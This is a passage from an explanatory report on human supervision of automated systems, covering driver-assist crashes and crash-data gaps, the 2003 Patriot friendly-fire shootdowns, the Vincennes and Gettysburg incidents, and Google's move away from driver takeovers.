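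This sequence of events comes from Xiaomi, which had an interest in showing that its car gave a warning and that a person was in control at the end. Even by Xiaomi's account, the driver had been in control for only a few seconds before the crash. A carmaker that reported only whether its automation was on at impact would count this as a crash by a human driver. The US rules avoid that by including any crash in which a Level 2 system was on during the 30 seconds before impact.

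### Misuse by drivers or failure by designers

Carmakers answer that they tell drivers to watch the road. Ford states in its manual, "You are responsible for keeping your eyes on the road at all times." In its recall filing, Tesla conceded only that its controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse", which still places the original fault with the driver. This position has some merit. The man in San Antonio had received two alerts within half a minute, and the man in Mountain View is unlikely to have believed that playing a game on his phone counted as supervising the car.

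NHTSA replies that the misuse was foreseeable. A designer who knows that many drivers will look away can design the car to cope with inattention, just as it must cope with rain. A company can also change how two million cars behave with one update, which is much easier than persuading two million drivers. The people at risk may have had no say in how the car was driven. All three people killed in the two BlueCruise crashes were outside the Ford, and no warning in its manual could have protected them.

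A warning also has to describe the danger. Ford warned in its manual that the cruise control was not a collision-avoidance system and that the car might not detect unlit vehicles at night, but not that the cruise control would ignore a stationary car above 65 mph. An owner who had seen it slow for traffic hundreds of times would not easily guess that.

Stricter monitoring can also annoy drivers with false alerts, and annoyed drivers may stop using the system. This would be a serious objection if Level 2 systems clearly prevented crashes, but Cicchino found no convincing evidence that they did in the cars she studied.

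In August 2025, a jury in Miami had to divide the blame for a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida. A Tesla Model S ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend. The driver had Autopilot on and was reaching for a phone he had dropped. Tesla argued that he alone was responsible, partly because his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the car's control of its speed.

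The jury assigned 67% of the fault to the driver and 33% to Tesla. It set compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. Tesla said it would appeal.

The jury held the driver mostly to blame, but it rejected the idea that a driver's misuse leaves the manufacturer with no responsibility. Its percentages are a judgement about responsibility for one crash, so they don't show that a better-designed Autopilot would have prevented a third of such crashes.

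In letters in April, the NTSB (2026) asked Ford to make its monitoring systems add up short distractions and distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone. It also asked Ford to stop drivers from using BlueCruise with emergency braking switched off, and asked NHTSA to require comparable monitoring in every new Level 2 car. Since July 2026, the European Union has required all new cars to have systems that warn distracted drivers, whether or not the automation is on.

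### Missing crashes and uncounted rescues

Since 2021, NHTSA has required carmakers to report certain crashes involving Level 2 systems, such as those with a death, an airbag deployment or a vehicle that needs towing. But a company can report only the crashes it knows about. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, when its staff saw the driver's post on an owners' forum. It learned of the Philadelphia crash from the NTSB after a month. The data that Ford's cars routinely sent to the company did not include whether an airbag had deployed.

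By the NTSB's count, Tesla submitted 2,439 crash reports from July 2021 to December 2025, about 85% of the total. Ford submitted 35, and nine other carmakers submitted fewer than ten each. Tesla's cars report many crashes automatically, so ranking carmakers by these counts would penalise Tesla for detecting its crashes best. NHTSA nevertheless concluded that automatic reporting did not fully account for the difference between Tesla and the others.

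Tesla misses crashes as well. For the most part, it receives data only when an airbag or similar device deploys, and only if the car has a mobile signal and a working antenna. Airbags deployed in only 18% of police-reported crashes in the United States in 2021.

The records also contain little about what happened inside the car. No federal rule requires US cars to record whether a Level 2 system was on or what alerts it gave. In San Antonio, the main BlueCruise module failed to save anything about the crash. NHTSA had planned to propose adding such data to the standard for crash recorders but dropped the plan in 2025.

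Even complete crash reports would omit the cases in which a driver prevented a crash, for example by noticing that the car had missed a stopped lorry and braking in time. In the earlier model, crash reports count the errors that drivers failed to correct, *f*(1 − *q*), plus any crashes that drivers caused by intervening. They are not enough to estimate the number of errors *f* and the rescue probability *q* separately. NHTSA's 211 frontal crashes are consistent with supervision that does little, correcting 30% of about 300 errors, and with supervision that is very valuable, correcting 99% of about 21,000.

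The Chevrolet driver in San Antonio, who was driving without automation, avoided the Honda by changing lanes. Investigators know about her only because the Ford then hit the Honda. Carmakers could count at least some of the crashes that Level 2 drivers prevent, because a car can record when its driver overrides the automation and what its sensors detect ahead. But if the sensors never detected the hazard, the record would show only that the driver braked.

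## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In the first two weeks of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. Between the two losses, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to it.

### From radar track to launch

A Patriot battery has a radar, launchers and a control van where two soldiers watch computer displays. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries, and the Air Force controls when they may fire.

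When the radar detects an object, the computer opens a track, which is a running record of the object's position and movement. It classifies the track as an aircraft or a type of missile, based on the object's flight path and other characteristics, and shows a matching symbol on the screen. Those characteristics include whether the object answers an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a coded radio signal that the battery sends and a friendly aircraft's transponder answers. Coalition aircraft in Iraq used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, and an encrypted one, Mode 4. A friendly aircraft with a broken transponder doesn't reply, just as a missile wouldn't.

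The crew compare the track with any outside information they have and apply the rules of engagement. An operator then approves the shot in semi-automatic mode, or can halt it in automatic mode.

Hawley traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s meant to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where there are many more aircraft to confuse with missiles, and the Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. Crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, and the Army came home confident that it worked, though its record was disputed. In the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, the leader of a congressional inquiry said the best evidence supported between zero and four successful intercepts.

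Hawley warned the Army in 1992 about relying on automatic mode. He says the Army then shortened operators' training and staffed its crews with less experienced people.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reported that by 2003 Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft. Its job was to stop ballistic missiles, and it could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles. This restriction did little to protect pilots if the computer classified their aircraft as a missile.

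### The Tornado, 22–23 March

At 2:48 am local time on 23 March (still 22 March in Britain), two RAF Tornados were returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The second had just begun its descent and was at about 18,000 feet when a Patriot missile hit it, killing the pilot and navigator instantly. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF board of inquiry.

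The Patriot crew had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile was coming straight at them. The battery sent an IFF query and got no reply. Several things had gone wrong by then:

- **Classification.** The computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered the many types available worldwide, and the Tornado's descent fitted them. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.
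- **The Tornado's transponder.** It passed a ground check of Mode 4 before the flight, but the board found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission. The likeliest explanation was a power failure that the cockpit did not display. There were procedures for flying home without IFF, but the crew had to know that it had failed.
- **The battery's IFF codes.** The battery could send Mode 4 queries, but nobody had loaded its Mode 1 codes.
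- **Communications.** The battery still lacked its own communications equipment and relied on a neighbouring battery. The board thought that a fuller picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft.
- **Routing.** The Tornado followed the published speed and height procedures for returning aircraft, but whoever wrote them had not taken the positions of the Patriot batteries into account.

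The board concluded that the missing Mode 1 codes made the accident more likely. But if a power failure had disabled the whole transponder, the Tornado could not have responded in Mode 1 either, and loading the codes would not have prevented the accident.

Sources also disagree about how long the crew had. The board put it at about one minute, but *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than 10 seconds. The two figures may measure different things, such as the whole approach and the final decision. The board's figure seems better supported, since the board had access to the Tornado's data recorder and to American witnesses.

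A minute is far longer than most drivers get, and it may have been enough to ask the neighbouring battery about the track. The board believed that if the crew had delayed firing, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats and gave them little practice in recognising false alarms. Shukla's *Anatomy of a Fratricide* quotes a Patriot platoon leader who made a similar complaint about simulated air battles: "all it trains you to do is just react".

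### Did the crew approve the shot?

Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) says that the battery was in a semi-autonomous mode that required human approval for every engagement, and that the operator accepted the computer's mistaken identification. The Ministry of Defence likewise says that the crew launched the missile. US Central Command concluded that the crew "fired in perceived self-defense", according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Brookings says they acted on the computer's recommendation.

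Hawley's account suggests that the system fired automatically. He blames the Army's reliance on automatic mode for both shootdowns and says that after the Tornado was lost, crews changed their procedures so that the system could "remain" in that mode. The Defense Science Board also calls Patriot's operating protocol in the war "largely automatic". But neither explicitly says which mode this battery was using.

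The word "autonomous" adds to the confusion. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the system was in "autonomous mode" and attributed this to its communications equipment. The RAF board used the term to mean that the battery was working apart from its headquarters, which has nothing to do with whether a computer or a person fires.

The RAF board treated firing as the crew's decision and asked what would have happened if they had waited, which suggests that the crew approved the shot. This is not conclusive, because an official summary might use the word "fired" even if the crew had only let an automatic launch go ahead. The full American investigations remain classified.

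Which remedy would have worked depends on whether the system fired automatically or the crew approved the launch. If it fired automatically, a rule requiring human approval might have saved the Tornado, because a hesitant crew could have prevented the launch by doing nothing. If the crew approved the launch, such a rule was already in force and failed. The crew would have had a minute to decide, but almost no information except the computer's mistaken classification.

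### The F-16, 24 March

The day after the Tornado was shot down, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile at the radar, the only such missile actually fired in the three incidents. According to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*, the missile damaged the radar but hurt nobody.

The pilot presumably knew that a missile radar was tracking him, but may not have known whose it was. Philip Coyle, a former head of Pentagon weapons testing, told the Los Angeles Times that the pilot had done the right thing. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* reported that the battery's crew had left the system running automatically while they took cover. If so, nobody was supervising it, although the crew were still responsible for it.

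Other pilots had similar scares. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* quotes the historian Benjamin Lambeth, who wrote that "more than a few" aircrews that Patriot radars had locked onto had to manoeuvre hard, drop chaff to confuse the radar and call controllers to get the battery to break off.

### The F/A-18, 2 April

After the Tornado was shot down, some Patriot units began keeping their launchers on standby. Hawley says commanders apparently wanted a "second look" before the system fired. They left it in automatic mode, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready status.

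Mode and launcher status were separate settings, and together they determined what it took to fire:

| | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic mode | Somebody must ready a launcher and an operator must approve the shot | An operator must approve the shot |
| Automatic mode | Somebody must ready a launcher; the system then fires | The system fires unless somebody stops it |

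On 2 April, batteries protecting American troops near Karbala reported an incoming ballistic missile. Hawley says it was a false track, which investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference with the radar. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted to prepare to fire, but the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the order amounted to a command to fire. He either did not know this or forgot it under pressure.

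The interceptor was a PAC-3, a newer Patriot missile that uses its own seeker to find the target as it gets close. There was no ballistic missile to find, and the seeker picked up an F/A-18 returning to its aircraft carrier. The interceptor killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. In his last email home, White had named avoiding Patriot missiles as one of his top concerns, according to UPI (2003).

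Central Command's published findings differ somewhat from Hawley's account. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported that operators at two batteries and a command center had all mistaken White's aircraft for an Iraqi missile. That suggests the aircraft itself produced the track, whereas Hawley says it happened to be near a false one. If Hawley is right, better IFF would probably not have prevented the launch, because there was nothing at the supposed missile's position to answer a query.

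The second battery's report may also have looked like independent confirmation. But if interference had affected both radars, they could have been wrong for the same reason. Scharre worries more generally that identical machines can all fail in the same way, whereas people tend to make different mistakes.

The standby rule was meant to give people a veto, and for a while it did. But it relied on a control that was also used to get the launchers ready, so the director could lift the veto by accident. Some Autopilot drivers made a similar mistake when they turned the wheel and did not realise that they had switched off the automatic steering. The director's order still did not make Patriot more dangerous than it would have been without supervision, since with its launchers ready from the start, the system would presumably have fired at the false track sooner.

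An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for failing to abort the interceptor after launch, because it judged he had enough evidence to do so. Hawley attributes this judgment to hindsight bias and considers the reprimand unwarranted. White also had very little time. *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a rewritten news report from NBC News Clone, says two interceptors destroyed his aircraft less than 10 seconds after he saw them launch. It also says Central Command found violations of the procedures for putting launchers into firing status.

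### Three explanations

The Defense Science Board, the RAF board and Hawley's team at the Army Research Laboratory emphasised different causes. None of them put a percentage on any cause.

| | Defense Science Board | RAF board of inquiry (Tornado only) | Army Research Laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation | The largely automatic protocol suited heavy missile attacks, not a sky full of friendly aircraft | The computer's missile criteria were too broad | The Army automated functions without checking whether operators could handle what was left |
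| Identification equipment | Mode 4 "performed very poorly" | The Tornado's transponder had a fault, and the battery lacked Mode 1 codes | Not one of its two central themes |
| Communications | Air-defence systems shared too little information, leaving a battery "very much alone" | The battery had only an indirect link to headquarters | Crews needed a better picture of the air battle than two people in a van could assemble |
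| Training | Operators learned to trust the software | Crews learned to fire early, not to spot false alarms | Training consisted of rote drills, and inexperienced people held key jobs |

The Defense Science Board listed IFF first. It noted that Mode 4 had performed badly in many exercises and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. An Army briefing that Government Executive obtained in July 2003 said earlier tests had also shown IFF to be unreliable, partly because too many queries could overload aircraft transponders. IFF failure fits the Tornado shootdown well but may not explain the F/A-18 shootdown.

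In 2004, Hawley's team read investigation reports, interviewed people at the Army's air-defence centre and watched crews train and operate. They concluded that decisions over many years had made such incidents almost inevitable. Tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, but software updates did not fully fix this and operators' training did not cover it. Operators therefore relied too much on the computer, which Hawley calls automation misuse. He does not blame them, because they did what the Army had trained them to do.

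Hawley's most important finding is that Patriot's developers knew the computer misclassified some tracks and assumed that operators would compensate, which nobody had tested. In terms of the earlier model, they were counting on a high rescue probability. Hawley reports that when tests did reveal human errors, officials often dismissed them as training problems to fix later, and mostly never fixed them. The Army's human-factors specialists shared the blame. For years they had concentrated on controls, displays and questionnaires, and their reports on Patriot did not mention comparable failures such as the 1988 Vincennes shootdown.

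The laboratory's explanation has its own limits. Major General Vane had asked it about human performance, so its emphasis on human performance is unsurprising. Hawley also had a reason to favour the explanation, since it supported his 1992 warning. One of the Army's investigators told him that the old paper "predicted everything that happened to Patriot", but Hawley says specialists can predict the kinds of error far better than their number or timing.

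The Army's own investigators supported much of his account. In passages that Hawley quotes, they criticised the Army's "fascination with and blind faith in technology" and called Patriot "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard". According to the July 2003 briefing, officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had faded. Bainbridge expected people who supervise machines to lose skills in this way, though here the choice of training also contributed.

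National interests may have influenced what each country emphasised. Central Command attributed the misidentification of the British Tornado to the failure of its transponder and found no negligence by the Patriot crew. The British board listed eight contributory factors, with Patriot's classification criteria first and the transponder sixth, but did not say the order was a ranking.

Assigning each cause a share of the blame would be misleading. The RAF board concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the engagement, and that a delay in firing probably would have too. Narrower missile criteria might also have been enough. If fixing any one of several faults would have saved the aircraft, each fault could be given all of the blame, and the shares would add up to more than 100%.

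Scharre uses the shootdowns as an example of a "normal accident", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for a failure that arises unpredictably from interactions within a complex system. Hawley also uses the term. However, exercises had already shown that IFF was unreliable, and tests had shown that Patriot misclassified tracks. The Army could have fixed either problem, even if it couldn't have predicted exactly how they would combine.

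### Two in 11 or two in 41,000

US Patriot units carried out 11 engagements in the main combat phase of the war. Nine were against ballistic missiles and two (18%) were against friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board compared these two fratricides with 41,000 coalition sorties and about 60 Patriot batteries. It estimated that batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even very rare errors would probably kill someone.

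| Fratricides compared with | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 11 engagements by US units | 18% | 2% to 52% |
| 41,000 coalition sorties | 1 in 20,500 | 1 in 170,000 to 1 in 5,700 |
| 2.46 million possible pairings of a sortie with a battery | 1 in 1.2 million | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 340,000 |

The confidence intervals treat the shootdowns as independent events with a constant risk, which is a generous assumption because procedures changed between them.

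The 18% figure is the share of Patriot's engagements in which the target was friendly. That would be useful to a commander deciding how far to trust a launch, but the figure depends heavily on how many missiles the enemy fires, even when the danger to pilots is the same. The same two fratricides would have been 2% of engagements if Iraq had fired 90 missiles and Patriot had engaged them all, and 100% if Iraq had fired none.

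The rate per sortie comes closer to measuring a pilot's risk, but it includes flights that went nowhere near a battery, so the risk to pilots who flew past one must have been higher. The rate per pairing makes Patriot look more accurate than it was, because it counts pairings in which the battery could not detect the sortie.

None of these rates measures how often people corrected the computer. Crews may have stopped some wrongful engagements before launch, and the pilots Lambeth describes escaped others, or at least believed they had. As with Autopilot crashes, the number of known errors is consistent with very different rescue probabilities. The probability is about 91% if Patriot made 22 such errors and people caught 20, but zero if it made only the two known ones.

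Patriot's errors also have to be weighed against the harm it prevented. The Defense Science Board judged eight of the nine missile engagements successful and the ninth probably so. It reported that no attacking ballistic missile damaged coalition forces or killed anyone. In April 2003, independent experts quoted in the Los Angeles Times had doubted such claims because those made in 1991 were exaggerated. The board had better evidence by the time it reported, since other sensors had observed eight of the engagements, but its full report is classified. Even nine successes out of nine would be compatible with a true success rate of about 70%. Nobody knows how many people the nine missiles would have killed, so it is impossible to tell from these figures whether Patriot saved more lives than it took.

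No Iraqi aircraft flew during the war, according to the Los Angeles Times. Crews who refused to fire at anything that might be an aircraft would therefore have let no enemy aircraft through. But people on the ground could have died if crews had hesitated over a real missile.

### The Air Force takes over authority to fire

After the F/A-18 was shot down, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, unless one of its controllers specifically authorised it. Hawley says this effectively took Patriot "out of the fight", because a ballistic missile often arrives before a crew can get permission. No battery fired again in that phase of the war.

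The restriction did no harm because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot needed to stop, which Hawley calls luck. All nine missile engagements had taken place in the roughly two weeks before the restriction, so commanders had reason to expect more. To protect their pilots, they accepted a risk to the troops and civilians Patriot was there to defend.

Hawley wrote in 2017 that the Air Force still had authority over Patriot's shots, but Brookings reported that as of 2020 crews could use automatic mode against ballistic missiles. Both accounts can be true if the Air Force gives permission in advance, though its control would then offer little protection against a false track that appears later.

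### New controls and slower changes in training

The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, fixing Mode 4 and setting up safe return corridors for aircraft. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes a new setting, Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly before the system fires. It replaced the practice of putting launchers on standby. Unlike a launcher's ready status, consent to fire has only one meaning, so Weapon Safe should prevent the kind of mistake that killed White. It does not help an operator who consents because the screen shows the wrong symbol.

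The Army also developed a fire coordination centre for battalion headquarters, modelled on the combat information centre of a warship. The new centre was meant to combine more sources of information and take over the decision to fire from the small crews in the vans. Combining more sources addresses the lack of independent information more directly than adding an approval step. But the larger team also had to act quickly enough, and the Army still needed to test whether it could.

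The British changes were mostly to aircraft. The RAF's reviewing commander recommended that every crew test its IFF with a ground or air controller after take-off, and that engineers modify the Tornado to give a cockpit warning whenever the IFF fails. Both changes are cheap, and neither depends on a Patriot crew noticing a problem.

The Army added incidents like those of 2003 to its courses and taught trainees how to question the computer's classifications. Hawley thinks that perhaps the most important change was that the Army accepted the system can be wrong. But it did not substantially lengthen training. His team and the Air Defense School demonstrated a new way of teaching, based on repeated, guided practice with difficult cases. Units could then acquire the extra equipment, but the Army did not adopt the teaching methods, which Hawley considered more important. Operators also continued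 to change jobs before they became proficient.

### Fratricides in later tests

PDB-6, the first major software update after the war, was supposed to correct many of the problems Patriot had in Iraq. Soldiers trained until the summer of 2006 for its operational test, which Hawley's team observed. Fratricides were still "all-too-frequent" in the test, as were conditions that could cause them, such as lost tracks and broken network links.

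Hawley does not give the number of fratricides or engagements, so the test results cannot be compared with those from Iraq. The test crews had missed many of their training objectives, which makes it hard to tell how much of the problem lay with the new software. Their poor training offers little reassurance, because the crews in Iraq had been badly prepared too. Hawley says the request to release the update to the field nevertheless mostly ignored the human errors and described the system as performing well.

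Later updates did not solve the training problem. *Patriot*, a fiscal year 2013 assessment by the Pentagon's testing office (DOT&E), covered a test of the PDB-7 update that ended in January 2013. The office found that training was inadequate for complex engagements, as it had been in tests of the two previous updates. The Army had transferred many of the test unit's experienced operators to units that were about to deploy. The update improved performance against some threats and worsened it against others, but the details are classified.

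Patriot did much better in flight tests that year, intercepting four short-range ballistic missiles and three cruise missiles in five tests. These tests mainly showed that the radar and interceptors could hit real targets, not how well crews watch for rare threats or avoid shooting down friendly aircraft. The office was still asking the Army to test Patriot in exercises with large numbers of different aircraft, and to launch targets without announcing them so that crews would have to stay alert for longer. It was also still asking for a flight test against an anti-radiation missile, a decade after Patriot had mistaken the Tornado for one.

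The Defense Science Board had expected Patriot to merge gradually with MEADS, a new air-defence system with all-round radar coverage and better links to other sensors. This was meant to be a long-term remedy, but the Pentagon decided not to field MEADS, and American involvement in its development ended in 2013.

In 2017 Hawley reported that incidents like those in Iraq still occurred during operational tests, particularly when events departed from the script and operators faced situations they had not trained for.

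### Human control in a mass missile attack

For about 20 years, American air-defence systems had operated under a requirement for "positive human control". Hawley says nobody defined the requirement clearly and that it had little effect on how the Army developed or used the systems. His complaint that officials accepted a "warm body" at the controls applies to both disputed versions of the Tornado shootdown. The crew met almost any formal test of human control if they approved the launch, and if the computer fired, their power to stop it could also have satisfied officials.

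Yet he does not want to remove the automation. In a saturation attack, an enemy fires so many ballistic missiles at once that people who approve each shot cannot keep up. Suppose 20 missiles arrive within a minute and an operator needs 10 seconds to judge each track. The operator can judge only six, so requiring approval would leave 14 unanswered. An automatic system could try to engage all 20, but it might also fire on a friendly aircraft.

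The Defense Science Board also thought heavy missile attacks would require largely automatic operation. But it expected future wars to involve missiles and aircraft at the same time, and wanted operators to have more control.

Hawley recommended what he called prudent use. Crews would learn from experience which situations the computer handles well and which need a closer look, and would train on difficult cases rather than rote drills. Developers would test the system with skilled operators early enough to change its design. In 2017, he thought the Army still had a long way to go. Even with better training, he expected operators to make mistakes like those of 2003 for the foreseeable future.

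## Comparison cases with more human control, and with none

The failures of the Patriot crews and the Autopilot drivers do not show whether a person or a machine alone would have done better, but cases with more human control, or with none, give some idea. The captains of two American cruisers, the Vincennes and the Gettysburg, themselves decided to fire on aircraft that posed no threat. Robotaxis now drive millions of miles with nobody in the driver's seat.

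### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight across the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system, which links radar, computers and missiles, tracked the airliner. The crew decided what it was, and the captain, Will Rogers, ordered the launch while his ship was also fighting Iranian gunboats.

According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*, the crew concluded that the aircraft was descending at the speed of a fighter. It was actually climbing, fairly slowly, in a civilian air corridor. The error remained in official statements for weeks. The Pentagon first said the aircraft was diving at more than 500 mph, but investigators found that it was climbing at between 400 and 475 mph, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically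 Inaccurate*.

The ship's computer records showed the airliner's climb, and a Pentagon official quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Report to Show Human Error in Downing of Airbus, ABC Says* said that Aegis had worked well. But the computer had contributed to the crew's mistake. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* explains that the computer had merged the airliner's track with one from another ship, USS Sides, and kept the other ship's track number. It then gave the airliner's old number to an American jet elsewhere over the Gulf. When Rogers asked about the old number, his crew told him that the aircraft was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet.

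This mix-up may not have decided the outcome. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out that Rogers already had permission to fire when he heard, 20 to 30 seconds before the launch, that the aircraft was descending. But a correct answer would have given Rogers a reason to stop.

The captain of the Sides, David Carlson, had correctly judged from his own, less capable radar that the aircraft was an airliner. He did not pass this on because he assumed that Aegis gave the Vincennes a better picture, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command. Carlson was not in a gun battle at the time, which may explain his better judgement just as well as any difference in the ships' technology.

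### USS Gettysburg, 2024

The cruiser Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. Shortly before 2 a.m. local time on 22 December 2024, during an attack by Houthi forces in Yemen, the cruiser fired two missiles at two American F/A-18s that were coming in to land on the carrier. The ship had identified the jets as anti-ship cruise missiles. The two crew members of the first jet ejected before the missile hit, and rescuers recovered them. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet.

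The Navy published its investigation a year later with many passages blacked out. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* and Air Force Times quote it at length. Much of the equipment that should have told the crew which aircraft were friendly was working badly:

- **Data link.** Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been unreliable for weeks. It failed altogether for about three hours that evening and came back a little over two hours before the shots.
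- **Identification.** The ship's IFF equipment had broken down intermittently throughout the deployment. The sailors on watch did not know that it was faulty that night.
- **Radar.** The Gettysburg had reduced its main radar's coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing. An early-warning aircraft overhead was also having radar trouble.

The crew thought all the friendly aircraft had already landed, and the two jets appeared in the system as "unknown". Because the crew believed their IFF was working, they took the missing reply as evidence of an enemy. Had they known it was broken, they might have treated the missing reply as meaningless. The Tornado's transponder fault in 2003 was the same kind of silent failure, but here the fault was on the ship that fired.

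The investigators nevertheless held the captain responsible. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* reports that they called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". They also found that the crew had relied too much on the ship's technology. According to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025), sailors across the strike group "possessed sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident". The investigators thought the admiral in command should have stopped the second shot.

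At 11:25 p.m. Greenwich time, the strike group's lawyer saw that a supposed enemy missile was marked as a friendly track, and someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The cruiser fired its second missile within about a minute of the first. Air Force Times reports that the officer overseeing the battle for the strike group gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. People aboard the cruiser either did not hear or ignored other calls to stop.

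The Navy mainly blamed the Gettysburg's lack of practice with the strike group. The ship had operated with the group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown and had rejoined it three days beforehand. It had taken no part in planning that day's air strikes. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) also lists a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for subordinates and colleagues speaking up when they think a commander is making a mistake.

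The list of broken equipment somewhat conflicts with these findings, because a captain whose instruments all indicate that a missile is coming has little reason to doubt them. Investigators who know what happened can also easily overrate the clues that pointed to it, as Hawley thought the Army had done in 2003. But the evidence was mixed, and the captain was responsible for knowing his ship's condition. The Navy has acted on both explanations. According to The War Zone, the Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, including an IFF problem that also affected other ships, and has introduced 15 training measures.

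### What an on-the-loop design would have changed

Aegis can also fire by itself at tracks that meet criteria set in advance, and the crew can stop it. But on both ships people chose to fire, and a crew convinced that an attack is coming can fire in an automatic mode as easily as in any other mode.

Automatic fire would probably have been no better for the Gettysburg and might have been worse. The computer would have had the same faulty IFF and incomplete radar picture. Someone would have had to use a stop control within about a minute, and the strike group took nearly five minutes to give any order. The ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it. The public version of the investigation does not include the reason, but if it was a person's hesitation, the approval step saved that jet's crew.

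The Vincennes case is a better argument for automation, because the ship's computer had the airliner's altitude right, and a climbing airliner would not have met sensible criteria for an attacking missile. But a system can track an aircraft correctly and still misclassify it. The RAF board found that Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were broad enough to include a descending Tornado.

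A computer that checked the person's decision might have helped more. Before the launch, it could have warned that the selected aircraft was climbing. Automatic emergency braking works this way in cars, where a person drives and the machine intervenes. It doesn't require anyone to stay alert for a rare event, and its crash data are much better than those for Level 2 driving. On the Gettysburg, such a check would have worked only if the computer had detected its own IFF fault.

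The captains of both ships were in the loop, since they approved their shots. But nearly everything they knew about the aircraft came from a computer or from sailors reading one, so neither captain decided without automation.

### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) said that "Kuwaiti air defenses" shot down three American F-15Es over Kuwait in March 2026, during an Iranian attack with aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members survived. The incident resembles the earlier Patriot cases, but the phrase "air defenses" does not establish that an automated missile battery mistook the jets for enemies.

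That inference is probably wrong. The War Zone's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report, based on three unnamed people familiar with the first accounts, that a single Kuwaiti fighter fired three missiles. Ryan's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* notes that the American statement had not specified whether the weapons came from the ground or the air. No official finding appears to have been published. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, still lists the three aircraft only as friendly-fire losses and cites the March statement. If the press reports are right, a pilot fired, but nobody outside the investigation knows what his instruments showed or what his controllers had told him. The case should not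 count as evidence for or against automated air defence.

### Why Google gave up on takeovers

In 2012, Google let employees from outside its self-driving project commute in cars that could drive themselves on motorways while a person supervised. According to Google's October 2015 monthly report on the project, the volunteers promised in writing to watch the road all the time and knew that a camera was filming them. Within weeks, one of them turned round at 65 mph to search the back seat for his laptop. In 2017, John Krafcik, then chief executive of Waymo, the company that grew out of the project, told reporters that the cameras had also shown people napping, putting on make-up and using their phones.

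Google concluded that people trust the technology as soon as they see it work, and then cannot easily resume driving because they have lost track of what is around them. The company stopped developing its motorway driving system and set out to build a car that would never need its passenger to take over.

Google didn't publish a count of these lapses, so its account is anecdotal and we don't know how many drivers were involved. The account also served Google's interests, since the company was by then promoting driverless cars. Still, it agrees with what MIT and IIHS later filmed in customers' cars, and Google's volunteers should have been more careful than most owners because they had promised to pay attention and knew they were on camera.

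### Waymo's crash rates

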